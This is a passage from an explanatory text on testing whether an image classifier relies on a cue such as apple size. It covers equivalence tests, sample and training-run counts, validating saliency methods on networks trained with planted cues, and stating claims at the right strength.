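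By Lakens's sample-size calculation, about 215 photographs would give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence in this example if the true average change were zero. Halving the tolerance to 0.01 would raise the number to about 860. Researchers therefore have an incentive to choose a wide tolerance, or to choose one after seeing the result. Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule exists and that researchers should state and justify their choice. For the apple grader, researchers could justify a tolerance of 0.02 by its effect on decisions. If only 1% of apples have a probability within 0.02 of the machine's threshold, changes of up to 0.02 can alter at most 1% of decisions.

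However, individual changes can be large even when their average is small. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and a roughly normal distribution, the output would change by more than 0.02 in about 84% of the photographs. The increases and decreases nearly cancel, as they did when the output depended on whether a and b differed. The test in the table therefore supports a claim about the average only. To claim that the network is insensitive in individual photographs, one can test the average absolute change or count the photographs in which the decision changes. If brightening the belt changes no decision in 300 randomly chosen photographs, one can say with 95% confidence that it would change the decision in fewer than about 1% of such photographs. The belt's brightness could still be a redundant cue, so joint edits need the same test.

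A claim about a training method needs repeated training as well as many images. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variation between trained networks from the variation between test items. A larger test set reduces only the latter. In one example, two training methods had AUCs within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. Each method had only two training runs, and in simulations based on those runs, the chance of confirming equivalence was about 3%. An 80% chance would need about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. The numbers will differ for image properties, but finding that one apple network is indifferent to the belt on average across 2,500 photographs similarly doesn't show that the next network trained on the same data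 will be.

### Planting a cue to check the measure

A measure can be precise and still be wrong. One way to check it is to train a network that has to use a known cue, then see whether the measure detects that cue.

Adding a predictive cue to the training images isn't enough to show that a network relies on it. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), a network learned to distinguish cats from dogs while 90% of the training images contained a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network's internal activations formed groups that matched the patch colours. This shows that the network encoded the colour, but it could also have used the animals to classify the images. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test, in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. The test was based on the assumption that a correct explanation would highlight only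 the background. When they trained a network on the same images, it could achieve high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both.

They avoided this by taking photographs of two similar bird species and reassigning the labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. Then they altered only the photographs with the positive label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring the image, or changing its brightness or hue. A network can do better than chance on new photographs only by using the alteration.

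They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, they computed five kinds of saliency map and measured what share of each map's total fell on the altered region. The share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for parts of the picture, did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP gave it 69% of the total on average, while a random map would give it 40%. The methods often detected a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence led to the negative answer.

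Results for text were worse. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used these words. People often read attention weights as a measure of importance, but these words received only 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of all words.

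An absent cue can also mislead someone who examines only the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network misclassified a sheep as a cow after training on photographs in which a coloured patch served as a shortcut. A heatmap of the test image couldn't highlight the patch because the image didn't contain it, but a method that also examined the training images found it. A more direct check would be to add the patch to the test image. If the patch's absence caused the mistake, the network's answer should then change to "sheep".

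Zhou and colleagues also varied how well the original content predicted the label. They kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, so r = 0.5 makes the labels random and r = 1 leaves them unchanged. If r is 0.8, a network that ignores the alteration can be right at most 80% of the time on average. For a nearly perfect network, the alteration's share of the combined Shapley values for accuracy must then be at least 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Many saliency maps fell outside the permitted range. The researchers recommend a "dry run" of any explanation method on networks that must use known features before applying it to the network of interest.

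To apply this check to size, someone could give the apple photographs random labels and enlarge every apple labelled first grade. A network that then reached 95% accuracy must have used something that the enlargement changed, but this could be redness instead of size. The check shows reliance on size only if the edit changes no other property that the network could use. A saliency map can't separate size from redness, because both change in the same region.

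A good measure should also assign low sensitivity to cues that don't matter. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a network on lists of 100 numbers in which only one direction separated the two classes and the rest was noise. They measured the smallest change that would flip the network's label. The median was 2.5 along the planted direction and 102 within three directions perpendicular to it. Within three random directions it was 28, because random directions overlap slightly with the planted one. The measure therefore found the known cue, but the contrast was much weaker when the comparison directions overlapped with it.

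Experiments with planted cues also show that a network's reliance on a cue depends on more than how well the cue predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In their first experiments, each example combined two cues into a list of 100 numbers, and the researchers made one cue more available by scaling up its contribution to those numbers. They trained networks on 3,200 examples, then tested them on a grid of 900 combinations, including many in which the cues disagreed. Their reliance score is 1 for a network that follows only the more available cue, −1 for one that follows only the other, and 0 for one that follows both equally. They subtract the score of a statistically optimal classifier,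 since some use of both cues is reasonable. One network's score exceeded the optimal classifier's by 0.53. When one cue had a large enough advantage in availability, networks preferred it even when it was less predictive.

In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, a ResNet18 network was biased towards the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even when the square's colour was more predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, removing parts of the background or its colour made networks rely more on the bird. A large, bright patch is therefore an easy test for a measure of reliance, and a measure that detects it may still miss a subtler cue.

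The reliance score also fails to distinguish some networks that use the cues differently. It compares how strongly the answers are associated with each cue, averaged over the grid, so a network that answers "yes" only when the two cues differ gets a score of 0, the same as a network that follows both equally. Validating a measure on networks that add up their cues doesn't show that it works for networks that combine them in other ways.

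### Writing the claim

A claim about the apple grader could take either of these forms, both with invented numbers:

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Property | the apple's area in pixels | the apple's area in pixels |
| Change | an editing program enlarges the apple | the program enlarges or shrinks the apple; as a check, a camera photographs the same apples from closer and further away |
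| Held fixed | the visible part of the belt | the visible part of the belt, the total amount of red, and the number and size of bruises, all measured after each edit |
| Range | 20% larger | 20% smaller to 20% larger, within the normal variation in the orchard |
| Images | 100 convenient test photographs | 2,000 photographs drawn at random from one season |
| Output | probability of first grade | probability of first grade and the machine's decision |
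| Effect size | +0.08 on average | +0.08 on average for larger apples and −0.07 for smaller ones; enlarging changes 14% of decisions |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the rise: 0.05 to 0.11 | 95% interval for the rise: 0.073 to 0.087; for changed decisions: 12.5% to 15.5% |

The weak claim is that enlarging apples by 20% with this program raised the network's average output by 0.08 in these photographs. This describes sensitivity to an edit, and redness or bruises could still explain it. The strong claim is that, for apples from this orchard and season, the machine's decisions depend partly on how large the apple appears. The evidence for the strong claim over the rival explanations is the measurements of redness and bruises, the opposite effect of shrinking, the agreement with unedited photographs and the count of decisions.

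The 14% could understate the network's use of size if another cue, such as the apple's colour, can substitute for size. Editing size and colour separately and together in the same photographs would test this. The strong version also covers only apparent size. If the orchard moves the camera closer, every apple will cover more pixels, and the network may accept apples that it used to reject.
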